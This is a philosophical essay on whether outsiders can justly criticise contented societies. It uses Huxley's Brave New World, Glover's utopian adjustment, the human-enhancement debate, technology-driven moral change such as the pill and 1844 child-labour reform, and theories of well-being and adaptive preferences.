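# Judging contented societies: adapted preferences, technological change and the Brave New World objection

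## Brave New World and the objection drawn from it

A contented society is one whose members approve of their way of life and would not exchange it for any other they know of. Philosophers disagree about whether an outsider can have good grounds for criticizing such a society, and the question is hardest where technology helped produce the contentment. The standard example is the World State in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), where nearly everyone is healthy, busy and happy, and which most readers find repellent. If the inhabitants' approval settles the matter, nothing is wrong with the World State, but if readers' disapproval settles it, people in any age may condemn the next merely for being different. By the same test, much of what people value today would be wrong because their great-grandparents would have disapproved of it.

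A preference is a person's ranking of one option or way of life above another, while a desire is a want for a single thing. An adaptive preference is one shaped by the options a person has or lacks. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster took the story as his model of adaptation because only the fox's ranking of the grapes changes, not the grapes themselves. In Huxley's novel, other people shape the characters' preferences in advance. *Preference adaptation and human enhancement* (Schermer, 2013) describes people whose makers have ensured that they cannot help wanting what they have.

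"Lifeworld" is Edmund Husserl's term for the everyday world of experience and value that people take for granted. A technological lifeworld is that world as a society's technologies have shaped it. One scene in the novel shows how deeply technology can shape it. A visitor reads *Romeo and Juliet* aloud to Helmholtz Watson, a gifted writer of slogans. Helmholtz admires the phrasing, then laughs helplessly at the talk of mothers and fathers, because his society grows its children in bottles and considers those words obscene.

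### The World State

Huxley set the story in London in the year 632 After Ford. Technicians fertilise eggs in a laboratory, grow the embryos in bottles and sort them into five castes. According to a New Atlantis essay for the novel's seventy-fifth anniversary, each Alpha or Beta comes from its own egg, while a single Gamma, Delta or Epsilon egg yields as many as ninety-six identical embryos. Farrell explains in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness* (2023) that the technicians also aim to give each caste the level of intelligence or stupidity that will make its future work enjoyable.

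Training after birth completes the conditioning. Nurses give infants electric shocks to put them off whatever their caste should avoid, and recorded voices repeat lessons to children in their sleep. Beta children learn this way to be glad that they are Betas, who work less hard than Alphas and are less stupid than Gammas. The system therefore produces the approval that a visitor later hears from a grown Beta. People relieve any remaining unhappiness with soma, a drug that soothes or transports them and leaves no hangover.

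The novel's defence of these arrangements comes from Mustapha Mond, one of ten World Controllers. He has read the books that he keeps from everyone else, and he gave up his own scientific work to govern. His opponent is John, "the Savage", who grew up on a reservation in New Mexico and got his education from Shakespeare. When John complains that the World State's culture looks horrible beside Shakespeare, Mond agrees. He explains that happiness always looks squalid next to the drama of misery, and that stability is never as spectacular as instability. He argues that great art needs people in torment and that open-ended science has consequences no one can foresee, so a government that puts stability first must do without both.

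Mond also cites experiments to claim that the rulers tried more generous arrangements and people liked them less. His predecessors once settled Cyprus with Alphas alone and gave them everything they needed for a good life, and within six years the island had a civil war. When the authorities gave lower-caste workers more leisure, the workers wanted a holiday from it. Huxley invented these results, so they are not evidence about real societies.

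The Savage answers that he wants not comfort but God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to old age, syphilis, hunger, typhoid and torture. The Savage claims them all, and Mond shrugs. Farrell points out that neither has misunderstood the other; they start from different fundamental values, which Mond calls postulates. Mond sums up most of the philosophical problem in a joke: "You can't play Electro-magnetic Golf according to the rules of Centrifugal Bumble-puppy."

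Conditioning sometimes fails. Helmholtz and his friend Bernard Marx are too conscious of themselves as individuals to fit in, so Mond sends them to islands to live among people like themselves. He regards this as a reward, since the islands hold the most interesting people in the world. The World State therefore does not simply crush its dissenters, but contentment on the mainland is near-universal partly because the discontented live elsewhere.

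### The argument in steps

A defender of the World State can build an argument from this material that does not depend on liking the place:

1. The technologies that a society lives with shape what its members value.
2. Values are the only standard that anyone, insider or outsider, can bring to the judging of a society.
3. The inhabitants of the World State approve of it by the values they have.
4. An outsider who condemns it appeals either to nobody's values, and then the verdict is groundless, or to the outsider's own, and then the verdict is mere loyalty to the time that produced them.
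5. So the outsider's verdict is no reason to think the World State worse than any other society.

"The Brave New World objection" is a convenient label for this argument, not an established name. The nearest earlier phrase is "the Brave New World argument", which the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford used in *Who's Afraid of the Brave New World?* (2003) for the case for banning human cloning and other techniques on the ground that they will lead to a society like Huxley's. That argument assumes that the society would be terrible, while the objection is a challenge to justify that assumption.

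Bertrand Russell came close to this objection in a review of the novel, which The New Atlantis quotes at length. He thought the World State would disgust every normal reader, and tried to explain why. He could sometimes make himself think that it would improve on the existing world, but could never make himself feel it. He attributed the disgust partly to people valuing happiness less than they suppose, and partly to their dislike of being moulded by experts. He judged this dislike irrational, since nature, chance and moral propaganda already mould every child. He concluded that people put up with clumsy moulding and "only object when it is done well". Russell was left with a strong revulsion and no reason for it that he was prepared to defend, which is the position every outsider must end up in if the objection is right.

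Later readers give some support to the charge of loyalty to one's time. The writer George Dvorsky called the novel "not the terrifying dystopia it used to be", in part because genetic techniques that once repelled people had become commonplace. A critic in The New Atlantis answered him with heavy irony. According to another piece in The New Atlantis, a character of the French novelist Michel Houellebecq goes further and calls Huxley's creation "the world we want to live in". If verdicts on the World State soften as its techniques become familiar, that alone cannot show whether the earlier horror was partly a matter of unfamiliarity or whether later readers have lost sight of something.

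The argument has a gap at step 4, because a value's local origin does not by itself limit its authority to the place it came from. A person may have learned in a particular schoolroom that seven is a prime number, but that doesn't make the belief any less sound. The defender will reply that arithmetic can be checked and values cannot, but that reply depends on premise 2, which can be read in two ways. It could mean only that people must use their own values when they judge, just as they must use their own eyes when they look. This is true but does not support the objection. It could also mean that nothing could make one set of values closer to right than another. The objection needs this second reading, but much of its plausibility comes from the first.

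If local origins discredit the outsider's disgust, they discredit the inhabitants' approval even more, because engineers produced that approval on purpose. Nobody's verdict would then count, which is not enough for Mond to defend his society. Anyone who accepts this argument must also accept it for slaves bred to enjoy slavery. Most people will find that absurd, but they still have to say which premise fails, and their answer must not also justify a Victorian in condemning the present for its divorces.

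A critic can answer this argument in only a few ways. One is to deny that approval counts for much when it comes from people who know of so few alternatives. Another is to argue that manufactured preferences lack the authority of preferences formed freely. A bolder reply, aimed at premise 2, is that some things make a life better or worse whatever the person wants, and that these lives lack some of the good ones. The English philosopher Bernard Williams suggested more cautiously that some kinds of appraisal lose their point between very distant societies, while others still apply. The critic can also look for evidence from people who have lived in both kinds of society, or check whether the objection just reflects an attachment to what is familiar. Finally, the critic can ask what people should choose beforehand, while they still have the values that the change would alter, instead of seeking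 a verdict on the finished society.

### Skinner's claim and Glover's answer

B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who wanted to reform society by the scientific control of behaviour, accepted a conclusion very like the objection's. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) he wrote that "a better world will be liked by those who live in it", and he argued that its designer should aim to please those future inhabitants. He thought that people who protest "I wouldn't like it" mistake their own conditioning for established values, and that a world built to please people as they are now would only perpetuate the present.

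The British philosopher Jonathan Glover took this passage as his starting point in *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984). He observed that if the test of a world is whether its people like it, planners can pass by changing either the world or the people. A sufficiently powerful technology could change both at once until desires and circumstances matched. Glover called this utopian adjustment, and it would meet Skinner's test perfectly. Two standard complaints about planned utopias are that future people will not share the planners' outlook and that conditioning will rob them of control over what sort of people they become. Utopian adjustment would answer both, because planners could design people who share their outlook and do not care about having that control.

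Glover replied that "contentment is not enough". People adapt to dreary circumstances by scaling down their hopes, which helps them individually but risks everyone settling for a much less good world than they could have had. He traced the appeal of utopian adjustment to what he called one-dimensional utilitarianism, the view that social policy should satisfy as many desires as possible and that a desire matters only in proportion to its strength. To test this view, he imagined Sisyphus Mark Three, a man who wants only to roll stones and does so happily. Suppose a controller of behaviour proposes to turn you into this man. You protest that your strongest desire is to go on shaping your own life. The controller answers that your future desire to roll stones will be even stronger and just as easy to satisfy, and someone who counts only the strength of desires has no reply to this.

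Glover thought that autonomy, a person's freedom to decide how to live, was a powerful objection but not the whole case. The utopian may reply that the new people will not miss their autonomy, but the same reply could be used to dismiss any complaint, including one about slavery. Still, respect for autonomy only forbids overriding the desires people have. It doesn't determine which desires they should have in the first place. An embryo has no desires to override, and Sisyphus Mark Three is free to stop rolling stones but never wants to.

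Glover illustrated the point with an imaginary place he called the Human Zoo. Its thousands of inhabitants are autonomous, contented and all different. One rolls stones, another hops about in complicated patterns, and others build towers out of marzipan or knit huge maps of the moon. Since they are free and varied, anyone who still thinks their lives poor must be objecting to the quality of those lives. Such lives are, in Glover's phrase, "internally adequate", since those who live them find them worthwhile and prefer them to any alternative they know of, so the objection has to come from outside. Glover saw that this returned him to Skinner's charge of prejudice. He had shown that Skinner's test lets in things that almost nobody with genes and an upbringing like ours would choose, but not yet that people with different genes and upbringings would reject them too. He also doubted that philosophy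 could prove one set of values valid against all others.

### The novel in the enhancement debate

Most recent arguments about the World State come from the dispute over human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's capacities above their present level. Opponents of enhancement treat the novel as a warning. In *Aldous Huxley Brave New World (1932)*, the American bioethicist Leon Kass (2000) described its inhabitants as human in shape but stunted in their humanity, and called their contentment spurious. He added that the real danger does not depend on World Controllers, because people who freely buy health, comfort and peace of mind can end up in the same condition.

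In a later lecture, *Brave new biology*, Kass (2006) reported how his students reacted to the book. They first complained about the castes. Kass replied that conditioning has abolished envy, that every caste is equally content, and that the World State is in one sense more egalitarian than any society on record. They then complained about the lack of freedom, which Kass thought serious but secondary, because free people can choose equally trivial lives. In his view the central defect was dehumanisation, which its victims cannot see. The exercise is useful whether or not one accepts his conclusion, because it removes the easiest complaints and leaves the kind of judgment the objection is aimed at, one that no inhabitant shares.

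Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist, faced the difficulty more directly in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He contrasted the novel with George Orwell's *1984*, where it is easy to see what is wrong, whereas in Huxley's world nobody is hurt and everyone gets what they want. He quoted Kass's description of the inhabitants as "happy slaves with a slavish happiness", then raised the opposing case by asking why anyone should remain loyal to emotional responses that evolution produced by accident. He answered that human nature exists and is a source of values, and conceded that the verdict on Huxley's world depends on that claim.

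Defenders of enhancement reply that the novel is a poor guide to what they propose. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, 2005) pointed out that the World State deliberately impairs its citizens' minds. Most have some degree of engineered mental disability, and nearly all learn not to want to think independently. Bostrom called them "subhuman rather than posthuman" and recommended defending individual choice against would-be controllers to avoid their fate. Blackford conceded more, agreeing that a society without love, deep feeling or serious achievement would be worth preventing, even by law, but he saw no evidence that cloning or looser sexual customs led to such a society. He argued that superficial resemblances prove little, because a society designed to be as pleasant as possible is bound to share some features with any society that has become more pleasant.

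*What is Living and What is Dead in Brave New World* (2013), a chapter in a book that defends mood-improving drugs, recommends setting aside the novel's extraneous features, such as the indoctrination and the use of alcohol to stunt embryos, before treating it as an objection to such drugs. This is sound advice, and it weakens Bostrom's reply as much as Kass's warning, because Bostrom's complaint depends heavily on the stunting and the coercion. Without those features, the novel still presents the harder case of a population of clever, uncoerced people who have come to want very little.

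The two camps mostly agree about the World State. Kass, Fukuyama, Bostrom and Blackford all condemn it by standards that its inhabitants do not hold. The camps disagree about whether enhancement leads to such a society. Blackford (2004), in *We Can Flourish as More than Human*, is the one who raised a prior question. He granted that future people may well prefer their society to ours, but asked whether they will be right to. He observed that Huxley's characters prefer theirs too, so preference cannot be what makes a society good.

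David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, comes nearest to siding with the inhabitants. *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (Pearce, 2017) reprints his 2000 essay on the novel. In the section *Things Go Wrong*, he dismisses "ill-effects" from which no one ever suffers as flights of fancy, and suggests that a happy dystopia ought to sound like a contradiction in terms. In another section, *False Happiness*, he calls it naive to suppose that our descendants' happiness must be false or shallow. Yet Pearce also dislikes the World State, complaining that it has "no depth of feeling, no ferment of ideas, and no artistic creativity" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*). The inhabitants do not suffer from these lacks either. Pearce could reconcile these positions by saying that better drugs would make the inhabitants happier, but then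 his objection is to a shortage of happiness, and it would not apply to a World State with a better version of soma.

### Huxley's second thoughts

Huxley was less certain of his position than the people who cite him. Farrell shows that in essays from the same years as the novel, Huxley held that civilisation would need eugenics and central control by an elite to survive, and that dictatorship and scientific propaganda might be the only escape from anarchy. He feared that the wrong rulers would use these methods for the sake of mass production. Many progressive intellectuals shared his enthusiasm for eugenics then, but few readers do now, so the World State's most famous outside judge is himself an example of how much a judge's values can depend on their period.

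In his foreword to the 1946 edition, Huxley criticised the novel for offering the Savage only a choice between the insanity of the World State and the lunacy of a private neurosis. He now imagined a third possibility, a decentralised community with co-operative politics. Farrell thinks the original choice captures the problem better, and for the purposes of this argument he seems right, since a more attractive alternative would only give the outsider something nicer to be loyal to. Huxley also wrote that the change that worried him most, the truly revolutionary revolution, will take place "in the souls and flesh of human beings". The Intercollegiate Studies Institute's *Huxley's Mirror* quotes this passage.

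Huxley developed the third possibility in *Island* (1962), his last novel. The people of Pala, an imaginary island, use science to improve their lives. They take a drug called moksha-medicine for insight, whereas the World State uses soma to keep people calm. They also condition their children. While breastfeeding, a mother strokes her baby, presses it against another person or an animal, and repeats the word "good", so that the child will grow up fond of whatever it touched. The islanders cheerfully admit that this is Pavlov's method used for a good purpose. Readers who prefer Pala to the World State must therefore object to what the World State trains people to want, rather than to manufactured preferences as such, and a well-conditioned Beta would object to Pala for the same reason.

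## How technologies change what people want and value

The World State conditions its citizens on purpose, but technologies also change what people value when nobody intends it. Philosophers use the term "technomoral change" for changes in moral beliefs, values or practices that technology brings about. The Brave New World objection starts from the premise that the technologies a society lives with shape what its members value. Few people dispute that premise, but how far it supports the rest of the argument depends on how technologies shape values.

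### Six mechanisms

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, describe six ways technology changes morality, by altering people's decisions, relationships or perception of a situation. They think ideologies, institutions and material conditions matter too.

The simplest way technology changes what people want and value is by adding options. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a body alive after its brain had stopped working, so doctors had to decide whether it was acceptable to do this to preserve organs for transplant. Most ethicists came to accept it. Technology can also change how risky a choice is. By some estimates, effective contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85 per cent to less than 5 per cent, and sex outside marriage then lost most of its stigma. Phone cameras have made some choices riskier, since a girl in a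 strict religious community who breaks its rules among friends may now be recorded by one of them.

Three of the mechanisms concern relationships. Communications technology makes new relationships possible, and people then have to work out what they owe to someone they know only through a screen. It can also add burdens to existing relationships. Once employees carried devices that received email, employers began to expect prompt replies, and some countries responded with laws against out-of-hours messages. Finally, technology can shift the balance of power in a relationship. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salespeople lied and bullied less once customers could compare prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up the phone.

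The last mechanism is a change in perception. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that ultrasound images led parents to see a fetus as a separate individual and, because the scan measures signs of disease, as a possible patient. The images probably confirmed the view of people who already regarded the fetus as a child, while others saw a medical condition about which they could make a choice.

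One technology can work in all these ways at once, as the smartphone does, and its effects can spread to values that seem unrelated to it. Danaher and Sætra cite the economist Marina Adshade's account of how contraception weakened the stigma of having children outside marriage. Contraception made sex outside marriage acceptable, but some couples didn't use it or found that it failed, and the stigma weakened as more unmarried women had children.

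### How a moral routine gives way

*Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) describes how these pressures change morality. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, Swierstra holds that morality consists mostly of routines so familiar that people do not notice them. When a new technology upsets a routine, people begin to argue about what they used to take for granted, and the argument may end in a new routine that later generations do not notice either.

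His main example is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands. Before the pill, the prevailing morality allowed sex only within marriage and only to have children. Abortion was a crime, and the law did not recognise rape within marriage. Within a few decades, most Dutch people accepted sex before marriage, couples planned their children, and rape within marriage had become a crime. This happened partly because the old norm had relied on the risk of pregnancy and disgrace to deter people, and the pill largely removed that risk.

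The pill also changed doctors' advice about contraception without changing the value behind it. Most general practitioners had discouraged contraceptives because the existing ones were unreliable, and they feared sharing responsibility for the abortions that would follow failures. Once a reliable method existed, the same wish to avoid abortions became a reason to recommend it.

Swierstra compares morality to a force field in which many norms compete, and technology changes how strongly each norm influences people and how many people it influences. Some Dutch citizens still live by the rules of the 1950s, and others had rejected those rules long before the contraceptive pill. In terms of preferences, most people changed how they ranked chastity, pleasure and independence, all of which they had already valued to some degree.

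A new option can also change the position of people who decline it. Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Swierstra adds that "can" sometimes implies "ought". Parents used to regard a child's severe disability as fate, and some found meaning in living with it. Embryo testing now lets parents avoid some of these conditions. Those who refuse the test have kept their old preference, but others now hold them responsible for it as a choice, so they may have to justify themselves.

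Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, think that this account is incomplete, because routines can change without disruption and a technology can unsettle people before anyone has used it. They argue that a change becomes disruptive when people no longer know which values apply. For example, in the 1960s, students and staff at a Californian university were unsure whether the campus health service should supply the pill. Black American women faced different questions, because coercive clinics had given them reason to distrust birth-control programmes, while black nationalist leaders urged them to have more children.

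This distress is useful because people who are unsure which values apply have a reason to compare the old ones with the new. Nickel and colleagues suggest that social media may bypass this stage by dividing people into groups that talk only among themselves. The World State bypasses it more thoroughly by conditioning citizens before they have any values to be unsure about.

### New concepts and new values

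People often need a new concept before they can settle such an argument. In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII what to do with comatose patients on ventilators, and he replied that defining death was a matter for doctors. According to Nickel and colleagues, one American newspaper took him to mean that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another that they could stop. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for what became known as brain death. These criteria counted more people as dead, so surgeons could take organs from patients whose hearts were still beating without breaking the existing rule that a donor must be dead.

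Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) use this case in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* to amend Danaher and Sætra's list. The ventilator created a new bodily condition but did not determine how anyone should respond to it. The moral change came when people classified that condition as a kind of death. Hopster and his co-authors call this conceptual mediation and distinguish three claims about it. The weakest is that moral change often depends on concepts. A stronger one, which they find plausible, is that it always does, because a mere change in behaviour is not yet a moral change. The strongest is that every moral change also requires a new or altered concept. Their amendment needs only the weakest claim. They add that familiar concepts can hold change back, for example when people refuse to call robots "moral agents" because they reserve the term for human beings.

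Citizens of the World State have lost some of the concepts they would need to understand a critic. When Helmholtz laughs at *Romeo and Juliet*, he cannot consider family life as an option at all, so he is not ranking it below his own way of life.

People can gain new values without giving up old ones. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, distinguishes simple change, in which most people exchange one set of values for another, from emergent change, in which values arise with a new activity. He imagines a Californian teenager in the 1990s who discovers the early internet and comes to care about open access and playful anonymity. The boy abandons no earlier values, because he is young and has done nothing comparable before. His online values may later conflict with those of people elsewhere. Nickel also describes differential change, in which the values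 of groups in the same society change in different ways. He says that historical research still has to test these categories.

The distinction affects what anyone can learn by asking people about a change. Someone who has exchanged one set of values for another may be able to report a loss, but Nickel's teenager has no loss to report. Nor does a Beta, because her society replaced an older way of life whose values she never held. Her lack of regret is therefore to be expected, whether or not the replacement was good.

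### Child labour

The British debates of 1844 on the labour of women and children in factories, and what happened after people stopped arguing, show the whole process. In *Values and the Environment*, the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg uses this case to attack the idea that protecting the environment always means giving up some prosperity. In the debates, the reformer Lord Ashley argued mainly on moral grounds, and the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, replied with economic arguments.

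The official record, Hansard's *Hours of Labour in Factories*, largely supports him. On 15 March 1844 Ashley proposed a ten-hour limit in the textile mills and left questions of trade to others. He estimated that workers tending the spinning machines walked between nineteen and thirty miles a day. He argued that factory work was destroying family life, and complained of women who met in clubs to drink, smoke and swear. Graham cited a factory inspector's estimate that a ten-hour day would cut wages by 25 per cent, and warned that foreign competitors were close behind. Another member read out the economist Nassau Senior's calculation that a mill made its entire net profit in the last hour of the day. By May, according to The Spectator's *Postscript*, Ashley could find only four arguments against him, concerning output, the value of the mills, wages and prices.

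The change was more gradual than Feenberg's account of a debate about abolishing child labour suggests. Graham insisted that the question was how long children should work, not whether they should. An earlier law had barred children under nine from the mills and limited those under thirteen to eight hours a day and those under eighteen to twelve. Ashley failed to get his ten-hour limit in 1844, and *The Ten Hours Act and its Supporters* (Gash, 1973) records that Parliament did not pass one for women and young people until 1847.

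Mill machinery had been adapted to young workers. Feenberg describes a photograph by Lewis Hine in which a girl of about ten stands in front of rows of cotton machines built to her height. Adults could not have bent over them all day, so ending child labour would have meant replacing the machines. Hine photographed American child workers between 1908 and 1924, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, so the picture illustrates the point but is not evidence about Ashley's Britain. But Ashley's figures suggest that British machinery was also being adapted to young workers. In thirty-five mills, the number of spinners fell from 1,088 in 1829 to 448 in 1841, while children and young people worked 473 new self-acting machines.

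These figures also help answer an objection that Feenberg considers, that better technology may have made child labour unprofitable and the law merely confirmed a change the market had already brought about. Feenberg replies that historians have repeatedly refuted such single-cause explanations. Ashley's evidence gives a more specific answer, at least for the 1840s, when improved machines were increasing the demand for children. Graham, who opposed him, said that earlier limits on hours had stimulated improvements in machinery. Law was therefore already influencing how technology developed, although neither speech can show what ended child labour later in the century.

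In Feenberg's account, the predicted ruin did not happen. Adults worked more intensively, and children who had spent longer at school became more skilled and disciplined workers. He thinks the gains more than covered the higher wages, though he gives no figures. People's idea of childhood also changed. Few had worried about children who worked on their parents' farms, but people in rich countries now think children should learn and leave earning money to adults.

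In 1844 the wages of children were something that a reform would sacrifice, but with this new idea of childhood, people stopped counting those wages as a loss. An economist could still work out how much a country loses by keeping ten-year-olds out of factories, but no parent feels poorer for it, because sending children to work there is no longer an option. Feenberg compares this to the money that most people could earn through prostitution, which they do not count as a loss because they do not regard prostitution as an option.

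### How design makes a change hard to undo

Machines are now built for adults and the economy depends on educated workers, so a return to child labour would be absurd even for someone who wanted it. Feenberg calls the rules that govern the design of such machines technical codes, and argues that they contain decisions about values that later engineers inherit without noticing.

His other example is the steamboat boiler. Philadelphia first consulted experts about exploding boilers in 1816, but Congress did not pass effective rules until 1852, after about 5,000 people had died. The rules required thicker walls and safety valves. Engineers now learn such requirements as part of how to build a boiler, and need not know that it took a political struggle to decide how much a passenger's life was worth.

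In *Brave New World*, Huxley imagined workers and equipment that fit each other. In one factory, Gamma dwarfs assemble dynamos at low tables. Anyone who wanted to stop producing dwarf workers would also have to replace the tables, and would find that the dwarfs liked their work.

The parallel exposes a weakness in Feenberg's reasoning. He says we should measure social wealth by how far people's actual desires are fulfilled, so an option that nobody misses does not count. Mond could say the same about families and Shakespeare. Any change, even a bad one, will pass this test once it is entrenched enough. Feenberg also appeals to the judgement of descendants, but this does not help if the change has shaped them too.

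The case against child labour is stronger than that, because people could see the reasons for it before their values changed. Graham told the House that he would support Ashley's motion if he consulted only his own feelings. He agreed that overwork harmed children, but opposed a shorter day because he thought it would ruin the people it was meant to help. The two men disagreed largely about the consequences of a shorter day, and later events could show which was right.

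### What the causes of a value show

None of these researchers claims that technology changes what is right. Danaher and Sætra limit their account to "social morality", the beliefs and habits people have, and say that moral truth may be the same everywhere. Nickel likewise offers his categories as descriptions. Their research supports the objection's first premise but not its second, that there is no standard beyond the values people hold.

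Explaining what caused people to hold a value does not discredit it, just as learning arithmetic in school does not make arithmetic suspect. If a causal explanation were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit the belief that children belong in school as well as the World State's belief in soma.

How people came to agree affects how strong their agreement is as evidence. Suppose 99 in 100 people conditioned like a Beta would approve of their lives whether those lives were good or bad. Learning that the Betas approve should then not change anyone's estimate of how good their lives are. Asking a million more of them would not help, because the same conditioning produced all their answers.

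Agreement carries more weight when it has other causes. Swierstra recalls that when he was young, hosts offered their guests cigarettes out of politeness. X-rays and computer analysis then showed what smoking does to the lungs, and the gesture became shocking. Technology caused this change too, but the instruments would not have shown the damage if smoking had been harmless, so the new disapproval reflects the harm cigarettes do. The pill is a mixed case. It made sex less likely to lead to pregnancy, and to that extent a cautious grandmother and her less cautious granddaughter could both have been right. The new attitude to pleasure is harder to explain this way.

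The same reasoning applies to the World State's critics. If most readers find the World State repellent because they grew up in similar families and read similar books, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. It also applies to the modern consensus on child labour. An economy that needs educated workers would have encouraged that consensus whether or not factory work harmed children, so the harm itself is stronger evidence against child labour than the consensus is. Ashley's informants had told him, for instance, that mill workers lost fingers mostly in the last hours of the evening, when they were too tired to be careful.

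## What the inhabitants' approval of their lives shows

Conditioning makes a Beta's approval poor evidence that her life is good, since she would have approved of a bad life too. But on some theories, a life goes well simply because the person enjoys it or is satisfied with it, so her approval would matter in itself and not as evidence of something else. If one of those theories is right, the engineers benefited her by making her contented, whatever method they used.

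### Internal adequacy

A way of life is internally adequate in Glover's sense only if the people who live it find it worthwhile and think it better than any alternative they know of. He included the first condition to exclude grim lives that people prefer only because the alternatives are worse. A prisoner may prefer his cell to the punishment block without finding life in the cell worthwhile.

Internal adequacy depends on what people know, because it involves comparing their lives with the alternatives they know about. Mond can therefore make the World State more internally adequate by locking up books, without improving anyone's life. Glover thought ignorance was only part of the problem, because an inhabitant of Brave New World might know everything an outsider knows and still prefer to stay. He therefore denied that internal adequacy was enough to justify creating a society. But he gave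 it some weight, holding that if two worlds are otherwise alike and only one satisfies its inhabitants, that one "has a large point in its favour".

### What theories of well-being say about the World State

A theory of well-being explains what makes a life go well for the person living it. Most philosophers follow Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) in sorting these theories into three kinds. Hedonism holds that well-being consists of pleasant experience, and desire-satisfaction theory holds that it consists of getting what you want. Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, so the inhabitants could approve of their lives and still be badly off. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) allows for a fourth kind, life-satisfaction theory, because judging your life is a different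 mental state from enjoying it or wanting something.

Life in the World State is very good by hedonist standards, because its citizens have frequent pleasures and brief pains, and they take soma to relieve whatever pain remains. Parfit preferred a version of hedonism on which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it, knowing what both are like. He borrowed the example of Freud, who near the end of his life refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Helmholtz makes a somewhat similar choice when he asks Mond to send him to an island with a bad climate because he thinks he would write better there. On Parfit's version, stormy weather may be better for Helmholtz than soma, but soma is still better for a Beta, since she would rather have it.

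On desire-satisfaction theory, the inhabitants of the World State can hardly fail to live well, because Mond's engineers designed it to satisfy their desires. Mond tells the Savage that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". Deception can still make a life worse on this theory. If you want your friends to be sincere and they are only pretending, your desire goes unmet even if you never find out. But a Beta really has the job, the lovers and the games of golf that she enjoys, not illusions fed to her by a machine.

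Life-satisfaction theory also favours the World State, unless it restricts which judgments count. One reason to restrict them is that people can be satisfied with their lives because of false beliefs. *The Elements of Well-Being* describes someone who is pleased with his life because he thinks he has good friends, wide knowledge and lasting creative work, but who could be wrong about all of it.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner developed the best-known restricted version. He held that a life goes well for someone who can endorse it by her own priorities, provided that her endorsement is authentic. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008) sets out the two requirements for authenticity. The person must be informed, meaning that no new information would change her assessment of her life. She must also be autonomous, so her satisfaction must not result from something like indoctrination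 or exploitation.

The inhabitants' approval of their lives largely meets the information requirement. Many of the novel's characters work in the hatchery and know exactly how people there acquire their tastes, and nearly all of them approve anyway. The autonomy requirement is harder to meet. Sumner introduced it to deal with people such as the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, whose reported satisfaction he was reluctant to take at face value. In a passage that Petersen quotes, he objects that such people never got a chance to develop values of their own, not that their values are wrong. The same objection applies to a Beta, although Sumner left open exactly what autonomy consists in.

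The requirement is too strong, however, as a condition on well-being itself. Petersen tests the information requirement with a case in which a man points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy. Your terror depended on a false belief, so on Sumner's theory it did not make your life worse, which is hard to accept. The autonomy requirement has a similar problem. The nurses' electric shocks make Delta babies afraid of flowers. If indoctrination cancels the value of a conditioned pleasure, it should also cancel the harm of a conditioned fear, and a grown Delta who panicked in a garden would be no worse off for it. Sumner exempted small children and animals from the autonomy requirement because they cannot be autonomous, so the same fear would count against the baby's well-being but not the adult's, which is stranger still.

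More plausibly, a conditioned Beta's pleasure is good for her as far as it goes, but her overall judgment of her life no longer has special authority.

### Why counting desires favours adjustment

Someone who distrusts overall judgments could count satisfied desires instead. But you can satisfy more desires either by changing the world to fit them or by changing them to fit the world. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Alexandra Zinke gives the example of Ann, who has a banana and would prefer an apple. You could give her the apple or make her prefer the banana, and a theory that values only satisfaction gives no reason to choose one over the other.

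Suppose that a person has ten equally strong desires, six of them met. The table compares three things someone could do for her.

| Action | Met | Unmet | Met minus unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Change the world to meet two more | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Delete the four unmet desires | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Add a hundred desires that are easy to meet | 106 | 4 | 102 |

A rule that maximises met desires favours adding desires, and a rule that minimises unmet ones favours deleting them. Neither favours changing the world, the only action that gives her anything she wanted at the start. Subtracting unmet desires from met ones doesn't solve this, because adding desires scores by far the highest and changing the world only ties with deleting desires. Nor does using the proportion of desires met, because deletion raises it to 100 per cent.

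An engineer who both removed the unmet desires and added ones that were already met would do better still, with 106 desires met and none unmet. Zinke describes this two-step procedure and imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that carries it out on everyone, removing every unsatisfied desire and then making people want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon happens to be even, they will want it to be even.

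Sumner would object that the number of fish has no effect on anyone's experience. In his view, nothing can make a person's life better or worse unless it affects, directly or indirectly, how that person experiences it. This requirement rules out the fish, but an engineer could easily add desires whose satisfaction people would notice, such as a craving for the sort of breakfast they already eat.

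It is sometimes reasonable to change a desire to fit the facts. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, and suggests that her parents should interest her in painting or sport. Xiang Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, describes a man who badly wants to be taller. He cannot grow, so he would be better off if he could want to be the height he is. A critic of the World State therefore has to explain why adjusting desires is wrong there when it is reasonable in these cases.

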